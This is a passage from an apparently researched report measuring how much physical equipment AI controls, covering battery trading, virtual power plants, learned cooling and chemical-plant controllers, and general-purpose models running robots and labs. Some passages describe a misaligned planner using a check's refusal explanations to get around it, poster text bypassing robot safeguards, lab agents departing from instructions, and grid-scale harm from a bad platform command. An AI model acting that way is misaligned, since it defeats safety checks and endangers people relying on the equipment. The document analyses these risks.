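| 5 pm | $90 | Hold | Discharge 100 MW |
| 6 pm | $150 | Discharge 100 MW | Discharge 100 MW |
| 7 pm | $140 | Discharge 100 MW | Hold |
| 8 pm | $80 | Hold | Hold |

The first plan brings in $29,000. Each megawatt-hour delivered cost about $35, including losses, so selling at $90 would be profitable. The battery still doesn't discharge at 5 pm, because it can deliver only two hours' worth and selling then would rule out the sale at $140. If the forecast for 5 pm rises to $160, the optimiser follows the same rules but moves 100 MW from 7 pm to 5 pm.

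Tesla's *Autobidder* page describes software that trades continuously according to parameters that a human operator sets and adjusts to reflect how much risk the trading desk wants to take. Nobody has to approve each trade, so this is closed-loop control within human-set limits.

### Whether this is AI

Much of this software is older mathematics, and calling it AI arguably uses the term too loosely. Linear programming, the basic method behind dispatch, dates from the 1940s. Kroposki notes that energy systems have used AI for decades, starting with expert systems, which apply rules written by engineers. According to the American Public Power Association, a NERC white paper makes a similar point about machine learning.

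The suppliers' descriptions partly support the objection. Tesla lists classical statistics, machine learning and numerical optimisation among the techniques in Autobidder. PortfolioEnergy, one of the Australian suppliers, builds on an open-source optimisation framework that its founders created in 2015 and that also runs hydroelectric plants. Gridmatic says it has a foundation model for the grid, but it uses that model to forecast and manage risk. Modo Energy reports that Gridmatic manages just over 300 MW of batteries.

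No large supplier publishes what share of its decisions depends on a learned model. Usually, it seems, a learned model makes a forecast and a conventional optimiser uses it to choose when to charge or discharge. If "AI-controlled" means that a learned model chooses the command, the published figures don't show even one gigawatt that clearly qualifies. Under the EU's definition of AI, the forecasting model would probably count and the optimiser might not.

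The objection is a good reason not to add these gigawatts to a count of learned control, but it is weaker when the question is physical leverage. As the example shows, the forecast largely determines when the battery charges or discharges. The software is also already connected to the battery through the market, so a company could replace the forecaster or the optimiser with a more capable model without changing the equipment.

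### Gigawatts under the largest platforms

The available totals measure quite different things:

| Company | Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluence | 22.8 GW | June 2026 | Power plants and batteries with an active software contract |
| Kraken | 5.7 GW | December 2025 | 3.2 GW of generation and grid batteries, and 2.5 GW in homes |
| Tesla, home batteries | 6.7 GW | September 2025 | Every Powerwall installed |
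| Tesla, grid batteries | 36 GWh | 2025 | Every Megapack in operation, measured by energy |

The largest figure, 22.8 GW, comes from the quarterly results of Fluence (2026), a US battery company, which defines it as contracts that are signed and active. The total covers both Mosaic, the most widely used bidding system in the Australian market according to Modo Energy's directory, and software that only monitors how wind farms, solar farms and batteries perform. Fluence doesn't separate the two, so the capacity its software can control is smaller than 22.8 GW, perhaps much smaller.

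Tesla doesn't seem to publish a current total for Autobidder. In 2021, Autobidder was running batteries that could hold more than 1.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of energy, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's "Autopilot for grid-type batteries" now manages over 1.2 GWh*. Tesla's *Las Megas Keynote* put its whole fleet of Megapack grid batteries at 36 GWh in 2025. If the average Megapack empties in two to four hours, the fleet can deliver energy at a rate of 9 to 18 gigawatts. Autobidder must run less than that, since owners can use other software.

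Kraken grew out of the British energy supplier Octopus Energy. The company points out in *No coal for Christmas!* (2025) that its 5.7 GW exceeds the capacity of Europe's largest coal plant. The comparison is generous to Kraken, because a coal plant can run for days, while most grid batteries are empty within a few hours.

Large-battery capacity is growing quickly, regardless of whose software runs it. The International Energy Agency's *Battery storage is scaling up and taking on a larger system role* puts worldwide additions at about 87 GW in 2025. In the United States, figures from S&P Global imply a total of about 51 GW by the end of March 2026, including 19.7 GW in the main Texas grid and 14.7 GW in California's.

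### Virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a large number of small devices, such as home batteries, electric cars or heat pumps, that software runs as one. When the grid is short of power, the software discharges home batteries and delays car charging. Cutting demand by a gigawatt helps balance the grid as much as adding a gigawatt of supply. Owners usually sign up in return for payment or a cheaper tariff, and can keep some battery charge in reserve for a power cut.

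The best recent measurement comes from *Tesla Powerwalls supply most of record 745 MW California grid dispatch* (Lambert, 2026). On 6 October 2026, home batteries in California run by Tesla and the solar company Sunrun sent a record 745 MW to the grid. More than 600 MW of that came from over 85,000 Powerwall owners. The companies had set the previous record, 580 MW, less than a month before. Both announced the October record, for largely the same batteries, so adding their claims would count many homes twice.

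Here too, the count depends on the unit, in this case owners or batteries. October's figures work out at about 7 kilowatts (kW) per owner. In September, about 110,000 Powerwalls supplied 517 MW, or 4.7 kW per battery. If each battery supplied about the same power in October, the average owner had about one and a half batteries.

Most installed batteries don't take part in such events. Tesla's *1 Million Powerwalls Installed Worldwide* (2025) says that one in four customers had joined one of its virtual power plants. According to EVwire, these plants included more than 213,000 Powerwalls by the end of 2025. At the fleet's average of 6.7 kW each, that is about 1.4 GW worldwide, compared with 6.7 GW installed. Enrolment is a contractual limit, but Tesla sends software updates to its energy products over the internet, so it can technically reach batteries whose owners never joined.

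Kraken mostly changes when home devices use power. In July 2025 it managed more than 500,000 of them, totalling just over 2 GW, or about 4 kW each, according to Kraken (2025). The total had reached 2.5 GW by December. An electric car can help only while it is plugged in, and can cut its demand only if it would otherwise be charging. The amount Kraken could shift at a given moment is therefore probably well below the total.

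Kraken and the utility enercity are building a system in Germany that will choose in real time whether to sell electricity, store it or turn it into heat, according to Kraken's *Virtual Power Plant* (2026).

Announced plans are much larger than anything these companies have delivered. Google is paying for a 1 GW virtual power plant in PJM's territory, ten times its first commitment (Stan, 2026, *Google funds a 1GW virtual power plant with Voltus in PJM*). Tesla, Sunrun and Renew Home agreed in June 2026 to offer more than 16 GW to utilities and data centre companies (Bonner, 2026, *Tesla, Sunrun, Renew Home announce 16GW VPP framework, focus on PJM*), over 21 times the California record.

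### One platform against a sudden loss

Grid operators keep reserves to maintain the electricity supply if a large power source suddenly fails. The largest sudden loss a grid is designed to survive is therefore a useful benchmark for how much power one platform can control.

Great Britain's grid is designed to survive a sudden loss of up to 1.8 GW. In mid-2025, around half of the UK's grid-scale batteries used Kraken's software, according to Enlit World. The country had roughly 5 GW of these batteries at the time, so Kraken's share was about 2.5 GW, more than the loss the grid is designed to survive. This estimate is consistent with Kraken's worldwide figure of 3.2 GW for generation and grid batteries a few months later.

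2.5 GW / 1.8 GW ≈ 1.4

If all those batteries were discharging at full power and stopped at once, the grid would lose 1.4 times as much power as it is designed to withstand losing. If they instead switched to charging at full power, the change would be 5 GW, or 2.8 times the design limit. British owners largely schedule their own batteries, so a platform there can change a battery's output without first winning a bid.

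These are upper limits, and the real figure is likely lower. The batteries rarely all run at full power in the same direction. "Powered" may include sites where another company's traders give the orders. Some batteries are under contract to support grid frequency, and their local controllers discharge them when it falls, whatever the trading schedule. Site controllers may also limit how fast output changes, which would give other plants time to respond.

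A national grid can lose more generation than its reserves cover without a nationwide blackout. On 9 August 2019, Great Britain lost about 1.9 GW of generation in quick succession after a lightning strike, when the operator was holding reserves for a loss of about 1 GW. Relays automatically cut off about a million customers, which stopped the frequency from falling further. Those customers had power again within an hour, though trains were disrupted for much longer. The episode also shows that reserves on a particular day can be well below the design limit.

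Elsewhere, the ratio depends on the size of the grid and on how much of it one company runs. California's record of 745 MW is about a quarter of the nearly 3 GW loss that the western North American grid is designed to survive. The Texas grid is designed to survive a loss of roughly 2.75 GW, equal to 14% of the state's grid battery capacity. A platform running 14% of that capacity could cause a loss that large by stopping all its batteries at full output, and one running 7% could do so by switching them from full output to full charging. Fluence's 22.8 GW of equipment is spread over many separate grids, so the total can't be compared with the reserves of any one of them.

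The calculation assumes that one platform sends a bad command because of a fault, a cyberattack or a choice by the software. Batteries on different platforms could also charge or discharge together because their software reacts to the same prices. Many power plants in continental Europe already change output together on the hour, as their schedules require, and the grid's frequency visibly swings. If several trading companies used similar forecasting models, their batteries might all wrongly charge or discharge in the same five minutes. A count of each platform's gigawatts would then understate how much power could change at once.

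## Buildings, data centres and process plants

In a typical AI-traded battery, a learned model forecasts prices and a conventional optimiser does the rest. Learned models have a larger role in some cooling plants and a few chemical processes, where the model predicts how the equipment will respond to each possible command, or chooses the valve position itself, and no person approves the result. Engineers have described several of these systems in detail, but counts of them are poor.

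### How a learned controller runs a cooling plant

Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water. Chillers, which are big refrigeration machines, cool the water, pumps circulate it, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Most of these plants follow a rule-based program called the sequence of operations, which switches machines on and off and gives each one its set points.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learned alternative. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, built it and tried it at two sites with Trane, which makes cooling equipment and building controls. The system repeats this cycle every five minutes:

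1. Sensors report temperatures, water flows and which machines are on. The controller uses 50 of the 176 available measurements.
2. The software generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all within fixed ranges. The chilled water set point, for example, must be between 40 and 52°F.
3. Ten neural networks predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes for each combination. They also predict 24 readings that have to stay within limits.
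4. The software discards combinations that would probably break a limit, and leaves a wider margin where the ten predictions differ.
5. It picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cycles, it tries a promising but less certain combination instead, to collect data.
6. The building management system, the local computer that runs the plant, checks the new set points and can change them. Ordinary control loops then adjust the equipment to reach them.

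If no combination passed, or the plant broke a limit by more than the agreed tolerance, control returned to the sequence of operations. DeepMind and Trane could also each switch the AI off by hand, after which only Trane could switch it back on.

Hand-written rules still determined how many chillers to run, which was one of the biggest decisions. The networks covered only the next 15 minutes, too short a period for this decision because a chiller shouldn't switch on and off more than once every two hours.

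### The optimisation in symbols

Let *s* be the current sensor readings and *a* a combination of settings. Let E be the predicted power use and T the highest water temperature that the networks predict. In simplified form, the controller has to

minimise E(s, a)

subject to a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max and T(s, a) ≤ T_max.

The software can guarantee the first limit because it chooses the settings, but the temperature limit holds only if the prediction is right. The controller therefore adds a safety margin, σ, the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions. It minimises E + σ_E and requires T + σ_T ≤ T_max.

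Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the controller is comparing four combinations (the numbers are invented):

| Combination | E + σ_E (kW) | T + σ_T (°F) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 + 5 = 415 | 42.5 + 0.3 = 42.8 | Allowed, but uses the most power |
| B | 385 + 8 = 393 | 44.4 + 0.4 = 44.8 | Chosen |
| C | 370 + 10 = 380 | 44.8 + 0.5 = 45.3 | Rejected |
| D | 380 + 20 = 400 | 44.2 + 0.5 = 44.7 | Allowed, but less certain |

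C would save the most power, but its predicted temperature, though below 45°F, exceeds the limit once the margin is added. D has a lower predicted power use than B but loses to it because the networks' predictions for D vary more. In an exploratory cycle, the controller subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted power instead of adding it. D would then score 360 and B 377, making D the more likely choice.

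### From advice to direct control

DeepMind's first system for Google's data centres only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past sensor data to predict how efficiently a site would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to screen out recommendations that would break operating limits. In a test at a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

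Data centre engineers measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Evans and Gao equate the 40% result with a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the part above 1, but Data Centre Magazine (2026) misreports this as a 15% improvement in overall PUE. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, cutting the overhead by 15% gives about 1.10, but cutting the whole ratio by 15% would give 0.95, which is impossible because a site can't use less energy than its own computers.

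The operators learned useful practices from the advice but found that it took too much effort to carry out, and they asked whether the software could carry it out for them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that a cloud-based version was directly controlling cooling in "multiple" Google data centres. Each site's local control system checked the commands against its own limits, and operators could leave AI mode at any time. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%, even though DeepMind kept the system within a narrow operating range.

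The trial with Trane tested the method at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand.

| System | Who carried out the changes | Saving | Compared with |
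|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Operators | 40% of cooling energy | Apparently, periods without the recommendations |
| Google, 2018 | Software | About 30% per unit of cooling | The sites' performance before AI control |
| Trane trial, published 2022 | Software | 9% (campus) and 13% (complex) | Tuned rules on alternate days |

The Trane trial was the best test and found the smallest savings. Google's 30% is a comparison with the past, so other changes at the sites could have contributed to it. The Trane figures might be too low for an average building, since Trane had tuned its rules before the trial. They might also be too high for a full year, because the trial took place mostly in milder weather. The AI saved less in hot weather with high demand, when the machines were running near capacity and it had few options.

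Researchers also disagree about what to call these systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trial as reinforcement learning but not Google's data centre cooling, which may be a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) use both labels for a separate Google system for server-floor airflow, calling it reinforcement learning in the abstract of *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*. The label makes little difference to a count of learned control, because in each case a model trained on data shaped the commands.

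### Counting AI-run buildings

The number of Google data centres now under direct AI control is unclear. Data Centre Magazine describes a deployment across the company's global fleet, but it gives no number and attributes the results of the 2016 advisory system to reinforcement learning. The total could be anywhere from the "multiple" sites of 2018 to nearly all of them.

For commercial buildings, the survey treats the Trane evidence as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. Trane has since bought BrainBox AI, a Canadian company whose cloud software adjusts heating and cooling through a building's existing controls. Before the sale, BrainBox AI said it served thousands of buildings. This self-reported total is probably a better measure of how many customers have connected than of how much equipment the software runs.

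Buildings are also a poor unit for counting. Engineers measure cooling in tons, each about 3.5 kW of heat removed. One of the plants in the DeepMind trial handled loads of roughly 200 to 800 tons, or 0.7 to 2.8 MW. A small shop might need 20 tons, so a chain of 40 shops could need as much cooling as that campus plant at its highest load but add 40 times as much to the count.

Vendors can also choose what to count as control: every building that sends them data, only those where staff receive recommendations, or only those where the software writes set points itself. Even counting only the last group overstates how much the AI does. Both of DeepMind's trial sites would qualify, although they alternated daily between the AI and the old rules. Hours under AI control, multiplied by the cooling load, would be a much better measure, but no vendor seems to publish it.

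### Two valves at a chemical plant

The best-documented case in the chemical industry is a single distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. ENEOS Materials uses it at Yokkaichi, Japan, to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant supplies part of the column's heat, and steam supplies the rest. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to recover as much waste heat as possible without upsetting the liquid level, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems. Chai (2026), of Yokogawa, says in the slides *From Automation to Autonomy* that earlier attempts with model predictive control and rule-based automation had failed.

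Yokogawa replaced the manual adjustments with FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (Yokogawa, 2022). The companies introduced it in stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, and the model learned on it in 30 to 40 rounds of practice.
2. They examined the model's behaviour and retrained it if they couldn't explain an action or see a clear energy benefit.
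3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. The model then took direct control of the valves, within limits set by rules.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. Operators could stop it and return to normal control whenever they wanted, but some were unsure when to do so. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

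A revised model started after maintenance in April 2022. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing (Yokogawa, 2023), and has now used it for more than four years. It keeps the liquid level within 5% of the target and uses about 40% less steam than manual control did. These figures come from the vendor and its customer, who ran no alternate-day test like DeepMind's. Four years of routine use is still fairly good evidence that the controller works, though the exact saving is less certain.

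The AI at ENEOS acts one layer closer to the equipment than DeepMind's does, because it commands valve positions instead of set points, but it controls only two valves. ENEOS deliberately chose a job that conventional control had failed to automate. Its production technology manager, Yoshiro Sakura, said the company did not want to replace methods that already worked well. If other plants take the same view, learned control will spread first to jobs that conventional control has failed to automate.

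### Later sites and the wider industry

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process uses a solvent called amine to strip carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, a highly toxic gas, from natural gas. In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%. Fadhili counts as a second site, but its size can't be compared with Yokkaichi's because Yokogawa didn't say how many valves the agents controlled or how long they had run.

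AI control could now become easier to adopt. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) explains that the learned controller runs in the same local unit as the ordinary control loops, and that operators monitor it from their usual screens. It also reports that Yokogawa has deployed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, a cumulative total that includes systems without AI control. A plant with the new version still needs a model trained for its own process.

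Chai's slides give a rare breakdown of the controllers at one company, a global mining business with more than 30 sites in a region. It has 3,000 basic controllers, 1,500 discrete controllers (for on-off steps and sequences), 100 advanced controllers and 10 real-time optimisers. The advanced controllers and optimisers make up 2.4% of the total, and only some of the advanced controllers use neural networks. This percentage comes from one company, so it can't be generalised to all of industry. It also understates the influence of the advanced controllers and optimisers, since one optimiser may choose set points for many controllers beneath it.

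Cement works and refineries are harder to classify because they adopted advanced control long before the current interest in AI. Fuzzy logic, which turns operators' rules of thumb into graded rules, has run some cement kilns since around 1980. Two recent news reports on individual plants give no clear evidence of a learned controller. Tokuyama has adopted Expert Optimizer, a control product from ABB, according to Global Cement's *Tokuyama implements ABB's Expert Optimiser*. BFM Bourse's *Nippon Steel annonce des améliorations énergétiques et de qualité* reports energy and quality gains at a Nippon Steel cement plant that uses ABB's advanced control.

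Model predictive control is the main method in refining. By about 2000, suppliers had reported more than 4,000 industrial uses of it, with more in refineries than in any other kind of plant. Engineers often fit its models to data from plant tests. The worldwide count of AI-run process plants is either a handful or several thousand, depending largely on whether this fitting counts as learning.

### What a safety system can stop

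Other systems can prevent an accident when an optimiser gives a bad command. The Yokkaichi plant kept its alarms and interlocks, which automatically stop or block equipment in unsafe conditions. Sakura said the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

Some barriers are more independent of the AI's control system than others. A limit written into that system can fail along with it. A separate safety system has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, and the AI cannot send it commands. Engineers hardwire some protections, such as a pressure switch that cuts power to a motor. A spring-loaded relief valve needs no signal, because the pressure pushes it open.

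Suppose an AI is meant to keep a column half full, but a bad command makes the level rise. An alarm sounds at 80%, and a separate switch closes the feed valve at 90%. The AI can still move its own valves, but it can't raise the 90% threshold or reopen the feed, so the likely result is an expensive shutdown instead of an overflow.

This protection covers only the dangers that engineers planned for. An AI can still waste steam, spoil a product or wear out a pump without reaching the shutdown threshold. Safety devices may also protect equipment without protecting the people who depend on it. A chiller's cut-outs can save it from freezing or excess pressure, but they won't keep a clinic cool. Servers that switch off when they overheat avoid damage, but their users lose the service. A shutdown may be the safest response at a gas plant and still interrupt supply.

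A safety system also has to be in working order. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while a petrol tank was filling, and the independent switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. No AI was involved, but a learned controller would have depended on the same gauge and switch.

Sensor errors can mislead a learned controller in less obvious ways. In the DeepMind trial, the water had to stay below 45°F at the main supply sensor, but a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F at the main sensor and saved energy. This was correct as long as the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the AI would have learned to exceed the real limit while that sensor's readings stayed within it.

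Frequent controller mistakes also give the safety function more chances to fail. Suppose it fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it. If the controller creates dangerous conditions once every ten years, the two will fail together about once in 1,000 years. If a poor optimiser creates those conditions every year, they will fail together about once in 100 years. This assumes that the failures are independent, which they may not be if staff have bypassed an interlock for maintenance or an intruder has gained access to the safety controller.

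Most safety systems also protect one site at a time. A cloud service could turn off the cooling in a thousand buildings without exceeding any building's equipment limits. Local staff could switch back to the old rule-based controls, as they could in Google's data centres, but a building with no engineer on duty might stay hot for hours.

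## General-purpose AI models in charge of machines

The learned controller at Yokkaichi can only move two valves. Most of the larger fleets also run on software specialised for one job, such as mine dispatch, taxi driving or electricity trading. Worries about misaligned AI, however, centre on general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which can plan, write code and take on many kinds of task.

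No one seems to have published a count of the machines that general-purpose AI models direct. Most documented cases from 2025 and 2026 are trials with a single robot, a single laboratory or a few partner companies. The total is probably very small compared with Amazon's million warehouse robots, but connecting these models to machines is getting easier.

### From an instruction to a motor

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 is a good example of how a general-purpose model can move a robot. In a demonstration described by Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, someone asked a humanoid made by Apptronik to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. A task like this typically goes as follows:

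1. A planning model reads the instruction and the camera images. It divides the task into steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.
2. A faster model, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), takes one step at a time and turns it into short stretches of movement, using the latest images.
3. Local control loops drive the motors and keep each joint on course.
4. The planner watches the result, and either moves on to the next step or tries again.

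VLAs grew out of models that work with images and text. Google's RT-2, an early example, represented movements as tokens, the units a language model processes and generates. Its developers divided each direction of movement into 256 values. If one command can move a robot's hand up to 10 cm either way, each value covers about 0.8 mm. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents, RT-2 went through 6,000 trials and coped better than earlier systems with unfamiliar objects and instructions. Some newer VLAs use a separate component to generate movements.

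The work has to be divided because large models are slow. Suppose a robot's hand moves at half a metre per second. With some illustrative response times, it would travel this far between decisions:

| Layer | Time between decisions | Distance the hand travels |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 seconds | 1 m |
| VLA | 0.1 seconds | 5 cm |
| Joint controller | 0.001 seconds | 0.5 mm |

If the planner steered the hand directly, the hand would move a metre too far before the planner detected a mistake. A network connection adds delay, so Google offers a smaller VLA that runs on the robot. A slow planner also leaves the robot standing still between steps. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a streaming connection meant to avoid these pauses. In the demonstration, the planner fetched objects by calling the existing navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged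 robot.

### Which layer can refuse

The planner is usually the only layer that receives the whole task, so it is the natural place to build in refusals. Google tests whether its planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The planner can also stop the robot when someone comes too close.

A VLA has less information for judging whether a step is harmful. "Pick up the knife" and "hand it over" are both normal steps in a kitchen. Alt and colleagues worry about a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, an outcome a planner could produce through steps that each look harmless. The VLA might see the child through its camera, but developers would have to train it to treat that as a reason to stop. The joint controllers can limit speed and force, but they have no information about knives or children.

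Developers can also put checks between the layers. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, a system that offers each of a robot's skills to the model as a tool, along with the conditions under which the skill works. Every call is checked before it reaches the tool. If a call fails, the model receives a reason in words, such as the robot being too far away to grasp the target, and can then try something else. This makes the robot better at recovering from mistakes. But if a check explained its refusals in the same way, a misaligned planner could use the explanations to get around the check.

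Outsiders can also interfere with a robot's planning. Alt and colleagues cite trials in which text on posters and bags bypassed a robot's safety mechanisms. A limit on motor force wouldn't prevent a robot from carrying out the wrong task within that limit.

### What the models decided and what people did

| Case | The model's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini with Apptronik's humanoid (2026) | Planned the steps and produced the movements | Gave the instruction |
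| Claude with a robot dog (2026) | Worked out how to connect to the robot and wrote its programs | Connected a laptop, wrote the first prompt and approved commands |
| Claude with a Mars rover (2025) | Planned the route | Checked, adjusted and sent the plan |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo's laboratory (published 2026) | Chose which mixtures to test | Set the goal and handled reagents |

The Mars drives are the clearest example of advisory use. Claude planned routes for NASA's Perseverance rover, which drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Mars is on average 225 million km away, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to get there, and neither a person nor an AI on Earth can steer the rover live.

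Claude built each route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its work. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that NASA's engineers needed to make only minor changes, partly because they had ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen. The engineers also ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables. On Mars, the rover's own software evaluated possible paths as it drove.

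Anthropic gave Claude more direct access to robot dogs. In the first experiment, from August 2025, eight researchers with no robotics expertise split into two teams and tried to program the dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude took about half as long as the other, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Claude couldn't yet do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

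In a follow-up whose main title is also *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. It took less than ten minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. These times mostly reflect how long it takes to get an unfamiliar robot working. Claude still couldn't fetch the ball reliably. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with poor control, whereas people using a handheld controller learned to nudge the ball back after some practice.

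Much of Claude's work was writing programs. A program can run a fast control loop even if the model that wrote it is slow, so response time limits what a model can do live more than what it can set up in advance. Such programs also complicate the count, because a robot that keeps running one after Claude has disconnected is under programmed control, although an AI wrote the program.

Google's robot models may be in the most machines, but Google hasn't said how many. In July 2026 its VLAs were available only to early-access partners. Its planner was also open to other developers, who could connect it to robots that nobody would count. Boston Dynamics (2026) described its plan to put Gemini models in its Atlas humanoids as joint research. Another partner, the German company Agile Robots, has more than 20,000 units in operation in total, according to the news site Parameter, but most of them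 may have no connection to Gemini. Even if all of them ran it, they would equal 0.4% of the world's industrial robots.

Gemini also interprets images of industrial sites in Boston Dynamics' commercial inspection software for Spot. According to The Robot Report, the company planned to add alerts for puddles and unauthorised people. This use is closer to advisory, because the model doesn't need to steer the robot.

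Amazon's new Proteus may or may not belong in this group. Dresser told Reuters that an employee says what needs to be done and the robot "figures out the priority, the route, the timing". Reuters didn't name the underlying model. A language model might make all those decisions, or it might only turn the request into a standard transport order for conventional planning software. The existing Proteus works in the dock areas of 25 US sites. The new version can move across warehouse floors, but isn't due in Europe until the first half of 2027.

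### Laboratories

Laboratories suit general-purpose models because many instruments already accept commands from software, and an experiment can often wait a few seconds for the next decision. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for cheaper ways of making proteins without living cells. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

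According to the technical paper *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, an automatic check made sure that each of GPT-5's designs was properly specified. Ginkgo's software then translated the designs into instructions for its robotic equipment. GPT-5 chose the mixtures but didn't control the motors that handled them.

R&D World reported that the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, about 200 a day. It cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% from the previous best result, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions that AI wasn't responsible for all the gains. The trial is still strong evidence that a general-purpose model can direct a long series of physical experiments when other software handles the execution.

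A model that knows the science may still operate equipment badly. Zhu and Cai discuss a 2025 study in which AI agents ran an atomic-force microscope, which maps surfaces with a tiny probe. Models that answered questions about the subject well didn't always do the laboratory work well. Some also departed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking". The models may simply have been incompetent, but in a laboratory with dangerous chemicals, the result might matter more than the cause.

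In August 2026, Anthropic previewed a common standard for connecting AI agents to equipment. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the company's first move into physical AI. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* says the standard works with any device that has a programmable interface, and with models from any company. Each device gets a driver, which is software that reports the device's state and accepts simple commands. The driver also describes the device's features and safety limits in ordinary language.

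Partners have tried the standard with microscopes, robotic arms and machines that dispense liquids. The agent sometimes asked a researcher whether to stop, and an expert still had to diagnose some faults. Zhu and Cai point out that a common driver can't ensure that the stated limits are correct, or give a model an understanding of how liquids flow and objects collide. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) reports that only a small number of partners have access while they develop safety features with Anthropic. If the standard spreads, a general-purpose model could control many existing instruments without any change to their hardware.

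### What agents' tools can reach

Another way to estimate how much equipment these models can reach is to look at their tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside software and data. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Three of the categories are close to the machines in the earlier sections:

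| Kind of task | Tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and logistics | 1,358 | 0.77% |
| Industrial and agricultural processes | 664 | 0.37% |
| Energy and power systems | 199 | 0.11% |
| Total | 2,221 | 1.25% |

The 1.25% could include tools that don't control equipment and leave out some that do. A tool that only looks up a parcel's location could count as logistics, while one that moves a laboratory robot could count as science. Stein also classifies tools by type of action, and the "physical extensions" category, which covers robotic arms and laboratory tools, is a better measure of control over equipment. But the headline results combine this category with other actions, such as editing files and sending emails. The combined group rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mostly because of tools for using browsers and computers.

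Each of the three categories in the table accounted for less than 1% of downloads. Someone can download a tool without an agent ever using it. The survey also leaves out private tools, which factories would probably use to connect agents to machinery. An agent that can use a browser may not need a special tool, because it could operate any machine with a web-based control panel it can log in to.

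Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls from actual use of agents running on Claude. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The 0.8% figure can't be used to estimate the share of physical actions, because sending an email is irreversible and a robot can often put back what it has moved.

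One group of calls clearly concerned the physical world and involved moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories, including metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated these calls 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, so the agents seemed to be following fairly explicit instructions. Anthropic couldn't tell whether such actions were real or simulated. A sample of calls also can't show how many machines were involved, because a thousand calls could all go to one robot.

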